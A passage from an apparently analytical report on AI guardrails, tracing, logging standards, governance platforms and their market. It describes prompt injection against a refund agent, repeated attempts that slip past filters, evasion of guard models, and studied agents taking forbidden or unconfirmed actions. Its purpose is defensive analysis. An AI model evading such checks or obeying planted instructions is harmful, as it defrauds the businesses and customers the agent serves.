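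Misses can also add up, because a blocked agent may try again. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted 271 blocked attempts by one small model at only 141 different actions. If a filter misses 5 per cent of bad actions and its misses are independent, an agent that tries each action twice will get nearly 10 per cent of them through. Ray argues more generally that tests on recorded conversations may not predict how a filter will perform in use once blocking changes what an agent tries next.

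Every check also takes time. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cut the average review time for an agent's task from 4.80 seconds to 1.33 by replacing a language model fine-tuned as a judge with a faster guard. It reports no policy violations with either. OpenAI saves time internally by using small classifiers to select the content that its slower policy-reading model examines. It sometimes runs that model in parallel, so users don't have to wait. A parallel check works for a post that a moderator can take down later, but it would be little use for a refund, which has to wait until the check is finished.

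### How guardrails score in independent tests

Vendors publish flattering figures, so tests by people with no guardrail to sell are more useful. The broadest recent one is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). It compares 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated guardrails and general models that were simply asked whether a text was harmful. One of its test sets contains 1,100 clearly harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table shows selected results.

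| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict setting | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | Dedicated | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Dedicated | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
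| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Dedicated | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Microsoft's text analysis service (one run only) | Dedicated | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Dedicated | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The best dedicated guardrails match the best general models here and are much faster. They are also cheap. Checking a million requests with Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 one at a time, or about $4 in batches. But quality varies widely between products, and a well-known name doesn't guarantee good results. When a general model does the filtering, the effect of the instruction's wording depends on the model. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten points but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by between four and eight.

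A filter with a measured false positive rate of zero can still raise more false alarms than a large deployer's staff can review. With only 300 harmless requests in the test, the true rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent, or roughly 13,000 false alarms at the booking site. The test set also contains far more harmful requests than harmless ones, the reverse of what most businesses receive. The larger the share of harmful requests, the more of a filter's alarms are correct. If one request in ten were harmful, over 91 per cent of the alarms in the booking-site example would be correct.

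A vendor's figures can differ greatly from an outsider's, as they do for Lakera Guard. Check Point, a security company that announced it was buying Lakera, advertised detection above 98 per cent, false positives below 0.5 per cent and delays under 50 milliseconds. On prompt injection, one of the product's main uses, Waibl and colleagues measured 95.6 per cent detection and 14.4 per cent false positives. For a deployer with 999,000 good requests, the advertised limit would mean about 5,000 false alarms, and the measured rate about 144,000. The two sets of figures come from different tests, and Waibl and colleagues included network time in the delay. They also used the default configuration, so a carefully tuned installation might do better.

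Prompt injection is the weakness that matters most for the travel agency's refunds. PIGuard, a small dedicated detector, caught 92.1 per cent of injections with 0.3 per cent false positives. No general model caught more than 69.2 per cent, although the researchers had asked those models about harm, not specifically about injection. Every dedicated detector had an average false alarm rate above 25 per cent on harmless requests worded like attempts to get round a model's refusals. Some deployers would want to block those requests anyway, so the detectors would perform better by their standards.

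Waibl and colleagues did not test agents at work or real customer traffic. Their categories, such as weapons, hate and self-harm, are also barely relevant to a chatbot that misstates a cancellation deadline. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers. It again found that the balance between misses and false alarms varied widely between models, and that some blocked large amounts of safe content.

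Guard models also score lower on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard, which had the best overall score, was right on 91.0 per cent of prompts from public collections but only 33.8 per cent of newly written ones. One of IBM's models dropped by just 6.5 percentage points. The model makers may have trained on the public prompts, which would inflate those scores, but the new prompts were probably also harder. Most were deliberate attempts to get past a filter, which often succeed against current guard models. There were only 145 new prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

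Language matters just as much for a business with foreign customers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), whose makers offer their own guardrail, compares models by F1 score, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of bad content caught with the share of alarms that are correct. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, designed for many languages, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) likewise found that guard models did best in English and that English tests overstate how well they work in African languages. The gap can evidently be narrowed, but a deployer that checks only the English score will not notice it.

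### What a filter cannot supply

A filter receives text and proposed actions, but not the model's reasons for producing them. Suppose the agent proposes a refund to the wrong account. It may have obeyed the planted line, copied the wrong number from another booking, or never looked up the rule about payment cards. The guardrail blocks the payment in each case, which meets the agency's immediate need. To prevent the next wrong refund, a developer would need to know the cause, because each one calls for different training.

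The difference appears in experiments. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined the internal states of openly available models in simulated customer service and found that the models broke rules mainly because they had not checked them, and rarely after concluding that an action was forbidden. A deployer that rents a model over the internet cannot examine those states. A filter can read the reasoning that some models write out, but that reasoning may be as unreliable as the explanations that Reed and colleagues warn about.

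*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument against relying on outside filters. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering a model's prompts or outputs can be computationally intractable, and concludes that safe judgement cannot be left to a separate component. The proof rules out certain guarantees but does not estimate how often an ordinary filter will fail on the travel agency's ordinary email, for which the benchmarks are a better guide.

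A more common limit is that filters can't make the model more competent. If the hotel allows free cancellation until 72 hours before arrival and the model tells a customer 48, the reply is still polite, contains no legal advice and breaks no content rule. A filter that compares the reply with the hotel's terms might catch the error, and Microsoft offers such a check in preview for models, though not yet for agents. But after the filter blocks the reply, the model has to try again, perhaps with a hint, or an employee has to write the answer. If the model often gets deadlines wrong, customers will often have to wait.

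A gate in front of the tools cannot ensure that an agent finishes its work either. Ray shows that the gate can enforce rules about what must never happen, such as exceeding a daily limit, but not a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The payment has already gone out by the time the confirmation fails to arrive.

### Do hard limits make the model's reliability unimportant?

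Defenders of external tools can reasonably answer some of this by saying that the agency does not need to know what the model intends if the model cannot do the damage. AWS advises builders of agents to treat the model as untrusted, put the decision where the model cannot change it, and apply the check "regardless of how the agent arrived at the call". For example, a rule that refunds go only to the original card works equally well whether the model is manipulated, confused or malicious.

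Sankar and colleagues tested this idea on customer-service policies for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. They translated the parts that software can enforce into 45 formal rules, and proved mathematically that their guard program applies the rules correctly. Five models, with between 0.8 billion and 27 billion weights, then handled simulated customers. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed a record without the guard, and none with it. The guard most often blocked actions because the agent lacked authority, including 338 attempts to make a change that the customer had not confirmed.

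The guard did not help the agents complete more tasks. They completed 72.7 per cent without it and 70.9 per cent with it when it explained each refusal, a difference that could be chance. When it refused without explaining, they completed 68.9 per cent. Even with explanations, the agents later met the missing requirement and carried out only 9.1 per cent of the blocked actions. Changing the model made far more difference. Without the guard, the smallest model completed 48.9 per cent of tasks and the one with 9 billion weights completed 84.9 per cent.

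The same researchers tested their guard against deliberate attacks on agents in seven kinds of business. Attacks in which the user gave the harmful instruction succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the guard and 5.9 per cent with it. The rate for instructions hidden in material the agent read fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. However, the agents here had permission to read records but not to change them, and their success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, was the only business in which the guard provided nearly all of its protection without reducing success at those tasks.

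Hard limits also leave the agent able to cause harm through its replies. In customer service and travel, attacks that did their damage this way succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time with the guard and 41.0 per cent without it. The mathematical proof covers only the rules as written. It assumes that every important action passes through the gate, that the records used by the gate are accurate, and that whoever wrote the rules understood the policy.

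That last assumption often fails in small ways. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) traced the causes of 22 false alarms from formal rules. In 15, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary prose, but the list of approved recipients did not reflect this. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. One airline's policy, for instance, did not specify what happens to bags already on a booking when the passenger changes cabin. An employee would probably have asked a colleague, but whoever writes a formal rule has to assume an answer in advance.

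The travel agency can therefore make theft by a stranger very unlikely without waiting for a better model, as long as it knows exactly which payments to forbid. It cannot write a similar rule for every undeserved refund. A €500 limit and a check on the card would both allow a €400 refund to the correct customer even if she isn't owed it. Whether she is owed the money depends on the hotel's terms, its email and the date she cancelled, and the agency bought the agent so that its staff wouldn't have to check these themselves.

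## How do logging and governance software produce evidence of compliance?

When guardrails fail to block an undeserved refund, the agency can discover the mistake only afterwards, from its records. Regulators, insurers and corporate clients also want records, mainly as evidence that the agency supervises its AI. Observability and governance platforms supply records for both purposes, but a record that satisfies an auditor may not explain a mistake.

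### What a trace contains

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a call to the model, with its start and end times and a set of labelled facts called attributes. Every span except the first also records the identifier of the span that started it, so software can arrange the spans into a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for log records so that tools from different vendors can read them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight standard operations, including running an agent, calling a chat model, retrieving documents and executing a tool. The attributes recorded for these operations include the model requested, the model that responded, the settings used and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

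The names used to label trace data are not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in five successive releases. Version 1.40, for example, added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Version 1.37 replaced the label `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an auditor who searches two years of traces for only one of these labels may miss the traces that use the other. OpenObserve, which sells an observability platform, advises readers to treat the attributes for agents as provisional.

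Suppose the Lisbon hotel allows free cancellation until 72 hours before arrival. The customer is due on Thursday at 15:00. She cancels on Tuesday at 10:00, only 53 hours before, and mentions that her mother is ill. The agent refunds her €400. A shortened version of the trace might look like this:

| Time | Span | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | The whole task: agent version, conversation number, 14 seconds in total |
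| 10:00:01 | `chat` | The model requests the booking |
| 10:00:03 | `execute_tool lookup_booking` | Arrival on Thursday at 15:00, €400 paid by card |
| 10:00:04 | `chat` | The model requests the hotel's terms |
| 10:00:06 | `retrieval` | One document found: number 417, relevance score 0.91 |
| 10:00:07 | `chat` | The model requests a refund of €400, after producing 610 tokens |
| 10:00:11 | `guardrail_check` | Below €500 and to the original card, so allowed |
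| 10:00:11 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | €400 paid |
| 10:00:12 | `chat` | The model writes the reply to the customer |

The agency had to invent the name `guardrail_check`, because OpenTelemetry's list has no standard operation for one, though it permits custom names.

An investigator can tell from these nine lines that the agent looked up both the booking and the terms before it paid, and that the guardrail applied its rules correctly. The investigator can also search for every other refund issued less than 72 hours before arrival and find out within minutes whether the error was repeated.

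However, the trace may not include what anyone wrote. OpenTelemetry leaves out the standing instructions and the chat history unless someone switches them on. There is good reason to leave them out, since customers' messages can contain passport numbers and medical details, but without them the investigator won't learn about the ill mother. The text of retrieved documents may also be missing. In OpenTelemetry's own example, the record of a retrieval holds only each document's number and relevance score. If the hotel has changed its terms since Tuesday and the agency kept no copy, nobody can be sure what document 417 said when the agent read it.

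There may be no trace, because storage costs money and many companies keep only a sample. If the agency keeps a random tenth of its traces, it has a one in ten chance of still having this one.

Even a complete trace with all the text would not show why the model granted the refund, which is the most useful thing to know. The model may have miscounted the hours, misread 72 as 48, or treated an ill mother as grounds for an exception. The agency could correct a miscount by having ordinary software count the hours, but an unwarranted exception calls for clearer instructions or a model that follows them better. To identify the cause, the investigator can rerun the request with one detail changed. If the model grants the refund in 9 of 20 reruns that mention the ill mother and in 1 of 20 that don't, the mention of her is the likely cause. This test works only if the model still behaves as it did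 on Tuesday, which the agency can't control.

### What only the developer can supply

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of the 610 tokens before the refund request were probably reasoning, which may well include the miscounted hours or the thought about the mother. But the agency might not be able to read it. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first model of this kind, when it released the model in September 2024, and later offered customers summaries. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, also returned a summary, but Anthropic charged for the full text. A trace can therefore record 610 tokens of output when the investigator can read only 80.

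Developers have a commercial reason to provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. But the summary is a poor substitute in an investigation, since it may omit the line that mattered. The full text would help more but would not be conclusive, because written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer. A deployer can avoid the restriction by running an openly released model on its own computers and storing everything the model writes.

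A second obstacle is that the model can change. Developers often sell a model under a general name that points to a dated version, and they can later point that name to a newer version. OpenTelemetry's conventions deal with this by recording the requested model (e.g. `gpt-4`) separately from the model that responded (e.g. `gpt-4-0613`). An agency that stores both can see when the version changed. Many developers also let customers request a dated version directly.

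But a model's behaviour can also change while its recorded name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse for some customers, as the company later explained. The model had not changed, so a trace would have recorded nothing unusual except the bad answers. The recorded name can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in a trace may differ from the actual one, because some services pass requests on to other companies' models. Developers also eventually retire old versions, sometimes before a lawsuit about one of them is over.

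The third obstacle is that a model can give different answers to identical requests. Models usually choose each token partly at random. A customer can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, or supply a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. But OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

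In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed why a model can give different answers to the same question. They put one question to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The computers that run a model process many customers' requests together, in groups whose size varies with demand. The size of the group affects the order in which the computers add up long lists of numbers, and therefore the rounding. A small difference in rounding can alter one token, and everything after that token may then differ. When the team rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

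The developer could largely remove all three obstacles by releasing the reasoning, keeping versions available and unchanged, and accepting slower computation for customers who need repeatable results. No observability platform can do this from outside. A law or large customer that required individual decisions to be reconstructed would therefore create a demand that external tools could not absorb. But that demand would be for auditability, which a developer could provide without making the model better at following instructions.

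### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards could create such a demand, since the AI Act specifies little about what most logs must contain. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is less advanced and went out for comment on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one links it to the Act, so that companies that follow it can be presumed to comply.

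In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed both as under development. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition of the international standard. If that date holds, companies with high-risk hiring tools will have less than six months to adapt before their duties begin.

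The 2025 draft requires companies to choose what they log according to risk. The triggers it lists include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and interventions by staff. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for relevant events, and specify what happens when the log is full.

The draft leaves companies considerable discretion. They must be able to link events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible "given the inputs and outputs". An agency could reasonably argue that nothing inside a rented model meets the feasibility condition. According to the introduction, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

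The draft standard allows the logging component to be an external service, such as an observability platform, so a company can meet the standard with a product it buys. The draft defines auditability as the ability to collect and make available the evidence an audit needs, so a system can be auditable even if an outsider with all the evidence cannot tell why the agent made a payment.

### A governance platform at work

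An observability platform stores what one application did, while an AI governance platform covers the whole organisation and is used first to identify its AI systems. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), an interview published by the research firm, calls a central inventory foundational and says it should include AI bought from other companies or embedded in other products. At the travel agency, the inventory would contain the refund agent, the hiring tool and perhaps a writing assistant that came with the email software.

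An AI inventory will be incomplete if people don't report all the tools they use. New York City's government relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a state audit covered by City & State (2026) in August. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting, more AI or both. Software can search a company's network and invoices for AI services, but it will probably miss a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot at home.

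Next, the platform classifies each system by risk, usually from a questionnaire. If the agency correctly reports that the hiring tool ranks applicants, the platform marks it as high-risk under the AI Act and lists the resulting duties. But if a manager describes the same tool as "administrative support", the platform may not list them.

The third job is to match each duty to controls, meaning the specific things the organisation does to meet it. For example, *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) breaks the Act into 31 items and compares them with a framework of controls for organisations that adopt AI. The controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and leave one out on purpose. The duty to make sure that staff understand AI corresponds mainly to a control that requires basic training for everyone who operates AI, with a record of who completed it. Mapping saves work because one control can count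 towards several laws, but it depends on judgement. Saxton drafted this mapping with the help of AI on 9 November, reviewed it the next day, and rated 26 of its 31 entries as high-confidence.

The training example also shows that compliance software can record something different from what the law covers. The law covers whether staff understand AI, but the platform stores a list of people who finished a course.

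The same thing can happen when the platform collects evidence such as approvals, test results and samples of traces. Suppose the agency's policy says that someone must test the refund agent before each new version goes live. An employee runs 200 test cases, the agent gets them all right, and the platform turns the control green. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. It could be higher for customers with ill mothers if none of the test cases included one. The platform has correctly recorded that a test took place, but someone has to judge whether it was a good test.

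Finally, some platforms enforce policies while the AI is running. Gartner argues that continuous enforcement is critical and that point-in-time audits are not enough. If the marketing department connects an unapproved model to the customer database, for example, the platform can block the connection. This is real control because it changes what the AI can do, but the platform, like the agency's guardrails, would have let the €400 refund through.

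At most, these steps require the frontier developer to supply documents. The agency might find in its test results that one model grants undeserved refunds twice as often as another, and switch models. That would put pressure on the developer, but only because the agency chose to compare models, and a platform can collect plenty of evidence without anyone making that comparison.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

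Many companies want an outsider to confirm that their governance is sound. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 and adopted as a European standard in March 2026. According to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), it sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, and organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply it.

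An "AI management system" is an organisation's policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes, not a piece of AI. A certification body checks that these exist and meet the standard, and that the organisation follows them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

Two travel agencies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one rents a model that ignores planted instructions and the other rents one that often obeys them. The second agency should have identified the danger in its risk assessment and decided how to respond, but it can choose to accept the risk and record its reasons instead of adding a filter. A frontier developer can also obtain the certificate, which covers how the company manages its work and is not a test result for any of its models.

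Management systems also came first in the European standards for the AI Act. EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, appeared in July 2026. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a formal route to showing compliance where the law had given no detailed standard. In the same month, Luxembourg's data sheet still listed the European standards on cybersecurity, bias, risk management and human oversight as under development. For now, this favours spending on governance, because a company can build its processes to a finished standard but cannot yet know how well its hiring tool will have to resist a hidden line in a CV.

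### Does governance software make governance better?

Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance.

This is a correlation, and the platforms need not have caused any of it. Suppose half of the 360 organisations have a well-staffed governance team. Two thirds of these are highly effective, compared with one in fifteen of the others, whether or not they have a platform. Suppose also that well-staffed teams are more likely to buy a platform, so 150 of those 180 organisations have one, compared with 30 of the other 180. Then 102 of the 180 organisations with a platform are highly effective (100 with a well-staffed team and 2 without), compared with 30 of the 180 without a platform (20 and 10). Platform owners would be exactly 3.4 times as likely to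 be highly effective.

These figures are invented, and the platforms may well help. A team with a complete inventory can work faster than one with a spreadsheet. But Gartner's announcement does not define high effectiveness or give the share of organisations that reached it, and a company that has just paid for a platform has a reason to rate its own governance highly. A stronger study would follow organisations before and after they bought a platform and measure something outsiders can check, such as the number of undeserved refunds. Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could reduce regulatory expenses by 20 per cent, but that projection does not cover how the AI behaves.

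### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires evidence about AI and little else. Employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30 per cent) and 63 of 300 women (21 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 can keep using the tool and still meet the law's audit requirement.

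Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A broader search, covering the period up to early November 2024, found 116 public audits. Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may believe its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

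Official supervision did not make up for this. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. The department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

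Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted most of the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns its clients to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots now, and to decide which records to preserve before the department contacts them. A governance platform is a natural purchase for a company that follows this advice, and the company doesn't need a better model to follow it.

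### Symbolic compliance and its critics

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how evidence of compliance can come to replace actual compliance. She studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from company to company as the normal way to comply. Some of these structures changed how employers treated people and others did little, but they looked the same from outside.

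In Edelman's account, the decisive step came later, when judges began to accept the structures as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether the structures worked. The organisations that the law was supposed to regulate had thus helped determine what the law meant, which Edelman called legal endogeneity. In 2011, she and her colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period.

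The AI Act is open to the same process. Terms such as "appropriate" robustness are vague, companies help write the standards that will define them, and authorities must consider an organisation's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine. If regulators accept an inventory, a certificate and a list of controls marked as passed as proof that a hiring tool is under control, a deployer has little legal reason to ask for a more controllable model. This is the most plausible legal mechanism by which governance software could absorb demand for controllable AI. So far it is a prediction, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun and no court has ruled on them.

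New York does not fully fit the theory either, because most of the employers in the study by Wright and colleagues did not produce even symbolic evidence of compliance. An employer with a bad impact ratio has a strong reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Such evidence is therefore not merely symbolic, which is the basis of the main reply to Edelman.

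According to this reply, records that nobody reads today make enforcement possible later. The Comptroller's staff could re-examine companies that the city had already reviewed and find problems it had missed. A commissioner with subpoena powers can demand an inventory that a company drew up mainly to impress its clients. In a lawsuit, a trace can prove that the agent read the hotel's terms before it paid, and that the agency had seen forty similar cases and done nothing. It can also identify the model, which an agency needs to know to recover its losses from the developer. Without a trace, the parties would have to argue about whether anything went wrong.

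The reply is convincing where the law specifies what companies must record and someone has the staff to check the records, but weaker where companies choose what to record. The more an agency logs, the more it may have to hand over, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to keep logging of conversation text switched off and delete traces as soon as the law allows. The draft logging standard limits this by requiring companies to justify what they leave out, but privacy and storage costs count as justifications.

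Developers could also use records more directly, to train their models. The draft standard describes organisations that collect logs from similar AI systems on the market and use them to improve their own products. For example, a travel agency that sees three undeserved refunds a year may attribute them to bad luck. A developer with traces from a thousand such agencies would see 3,000, could notice that many follow a mention of illness, and could train the next model on those cases. The agencies would first have to store the conversations, remove their customers' personal details and send the rest to the developer, which would not have to give them anything in return.

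## How much is spent on these tools, and how much of it is due to regulation?

The travel agency might buy a guardrail because it fears a regulator, a thief or an unexpectedly large bill. Market forecasts total the spending on such tools without separating it by motive. They give a rough idea of how much is spent on the tools compared with the models they monitor, but surveys of buyers are better evidence of how much of the spending on tools is due to regulation.

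### The size of the market

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending on "securing AI" of $2.835 billion in 2026, $4.783 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It broke down the spending for the first two years as follows.

| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 18% | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 15% | 749 |
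| AI governance platforms | 275 | 10% | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 9% | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 48% | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 100% | 4,783 |

In the industry's usual terms, application security protects the AI applications that a company builds, and it includes most guardrails. Usage control restricts which AI services employees can use and what they can send to those services. A gateway is a single point through which a company's applications reach the models it rents, where software can route, count or block requests.

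Gartner's announcement does not define the "other" line, which makes up nearly half of the total. Observability platforms have no line of their own, and may be counted under "other" or in a separate Gartner category for platforms on which companies build AI applications. "Other" may also include products that have little to do with a model's behaviour, such as protection against theft of model files. The total is therefore only a rough estimate of spending on external tools. It is also a forecast, from a firm that sells advice to both vendors and buyers of these products and has little reason to understate the market's importance.

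For comparison, Gartner (2026) forecast in July that customers would spend about $28.3 billion on generative models this year ($23.4 billion on general models and $4.9 billion on specialised ones). Spending on securing AI equals about 10 per cent of that total, including about 1 per cent for governance platforms.

Gartner's growth rates imply that customers spent about $1.5 billion on securing AI in 2025, or 12 per cent of the $13.0 billion they spent on models. That ratio is falling this year, because spending on the tools is growing by 83 per cent and spending on models by 117 per cent.

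The true ratio may be well below 10 per cent, because Gartner's figure for models looks low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Together, those two quarters at one developer slightly exceed what Gartner expected all developers' models to bring in over the whole year. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic also sells finished products, which Gartner may count elsewhere. If customers are spending twice as much on models as Gartner forecast, they are spending about 5 per cent as much on the tools as on the models.

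### Two figures for AI governance

In February, Gartner expected spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026. In August, it put spending on governance platforms in the same year at $275 million, 44 per cent less.

The two figures most likely differ because they cover different things. The February figure was for "AI governance", which may include more than platforms. In February, Gartner also described the platforms as including enforcement while the AI is running, which it may have counted under usage control or gateways in August.

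Gartner could instead have lowered its forecast after the EU postponed its high-risk duties, but the growth rates make this less likely. The August figures imply that companies spent about $155 million on governance platforms in 2025. If the February figure covered the same products, Gartner expected spending to triple in one year and then grow by only about 20 per cent a year to reach its forecast of just over $1 billion in 2030.

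Gartner's explanations of demand differ too. In February it presented governance platforms as a response to the spread of AI regulation. In August it attributed the whole market's growth to companies' need to protect AI systems, deal with new vulnerabilities and defend themselves against attacks. If regulation explained all spending on governance platforms and none of the rest, it would account for about a tenth of the market. If it also explained a quarter of the rest, its share would be about a third. Nobody has measured this share, and companies often have several reasons for a single purchase.

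### What buyers worry about

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. Both McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) use this survey, so their figures don't independently confirm each other. The table shows four of the fifteen risks the survey covered.

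| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it | Change in active efforts since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | Up 16 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | Up 8 points |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | Up 3 points |
| Unintended actions by an AI system | 44% | 29% | Not asked before |

Many companies are concerned about compliance, but their efforts against inaccuracy and cyberattacks have grown much faster. Unintended actions, the risk most closely related to whether a model can be controlled, get much less attention than any of the other three. Companies also cite security more often than regulation as an obstacle to using agents. When McKinsey asked what stopped them from using agents at full scale, 62 per cent named security and risk, and 38 per cent named uncertainty about regulation. Guardrails may make agents acceptable to those companies.

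Regulation still has wide influence. Sixty per cent of organisations said the EU's general data protection law affected their approach to responsible AI, while 43 per cent named the AI Act and 36 per cent the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001. Only 12 per cent named no law or standard.

McKinsey concludes that companies are increasingly motivated by business value rather than compliance, partly because the perceived influence of some legal frameworks has declined. The survey figures only partly support this. The share of organisations naming the data protection law as an influence fell from 65 to 60 per cent, but the share naming the AI Act rose from 41 to 43 per cent, and the share naming no influence fell from 17 to 12 per cent. The last change is hard to interpret because the newer survey added two standards to the possible answers.

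Companies also buy these tools to control AI costs, which is a separate reason from regulation. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. According to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026), operating costs are limiting the use of AI at several companies, although most organisations in another McKinsey survey planned to invest more. An observability platform that counts tokens can show which application is wasting money, and a gateway can send simple requests to a cheaper model. CIO Dive links rising interest in AI governance to wasted spending, employees' use of unapproved AI tools and cyber risk. A company that buys a gateway to cut its bill may later use the gateway's records to satisfy an auditor, but the law did not cause the purchase.

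### Official figures from the United Kingdom

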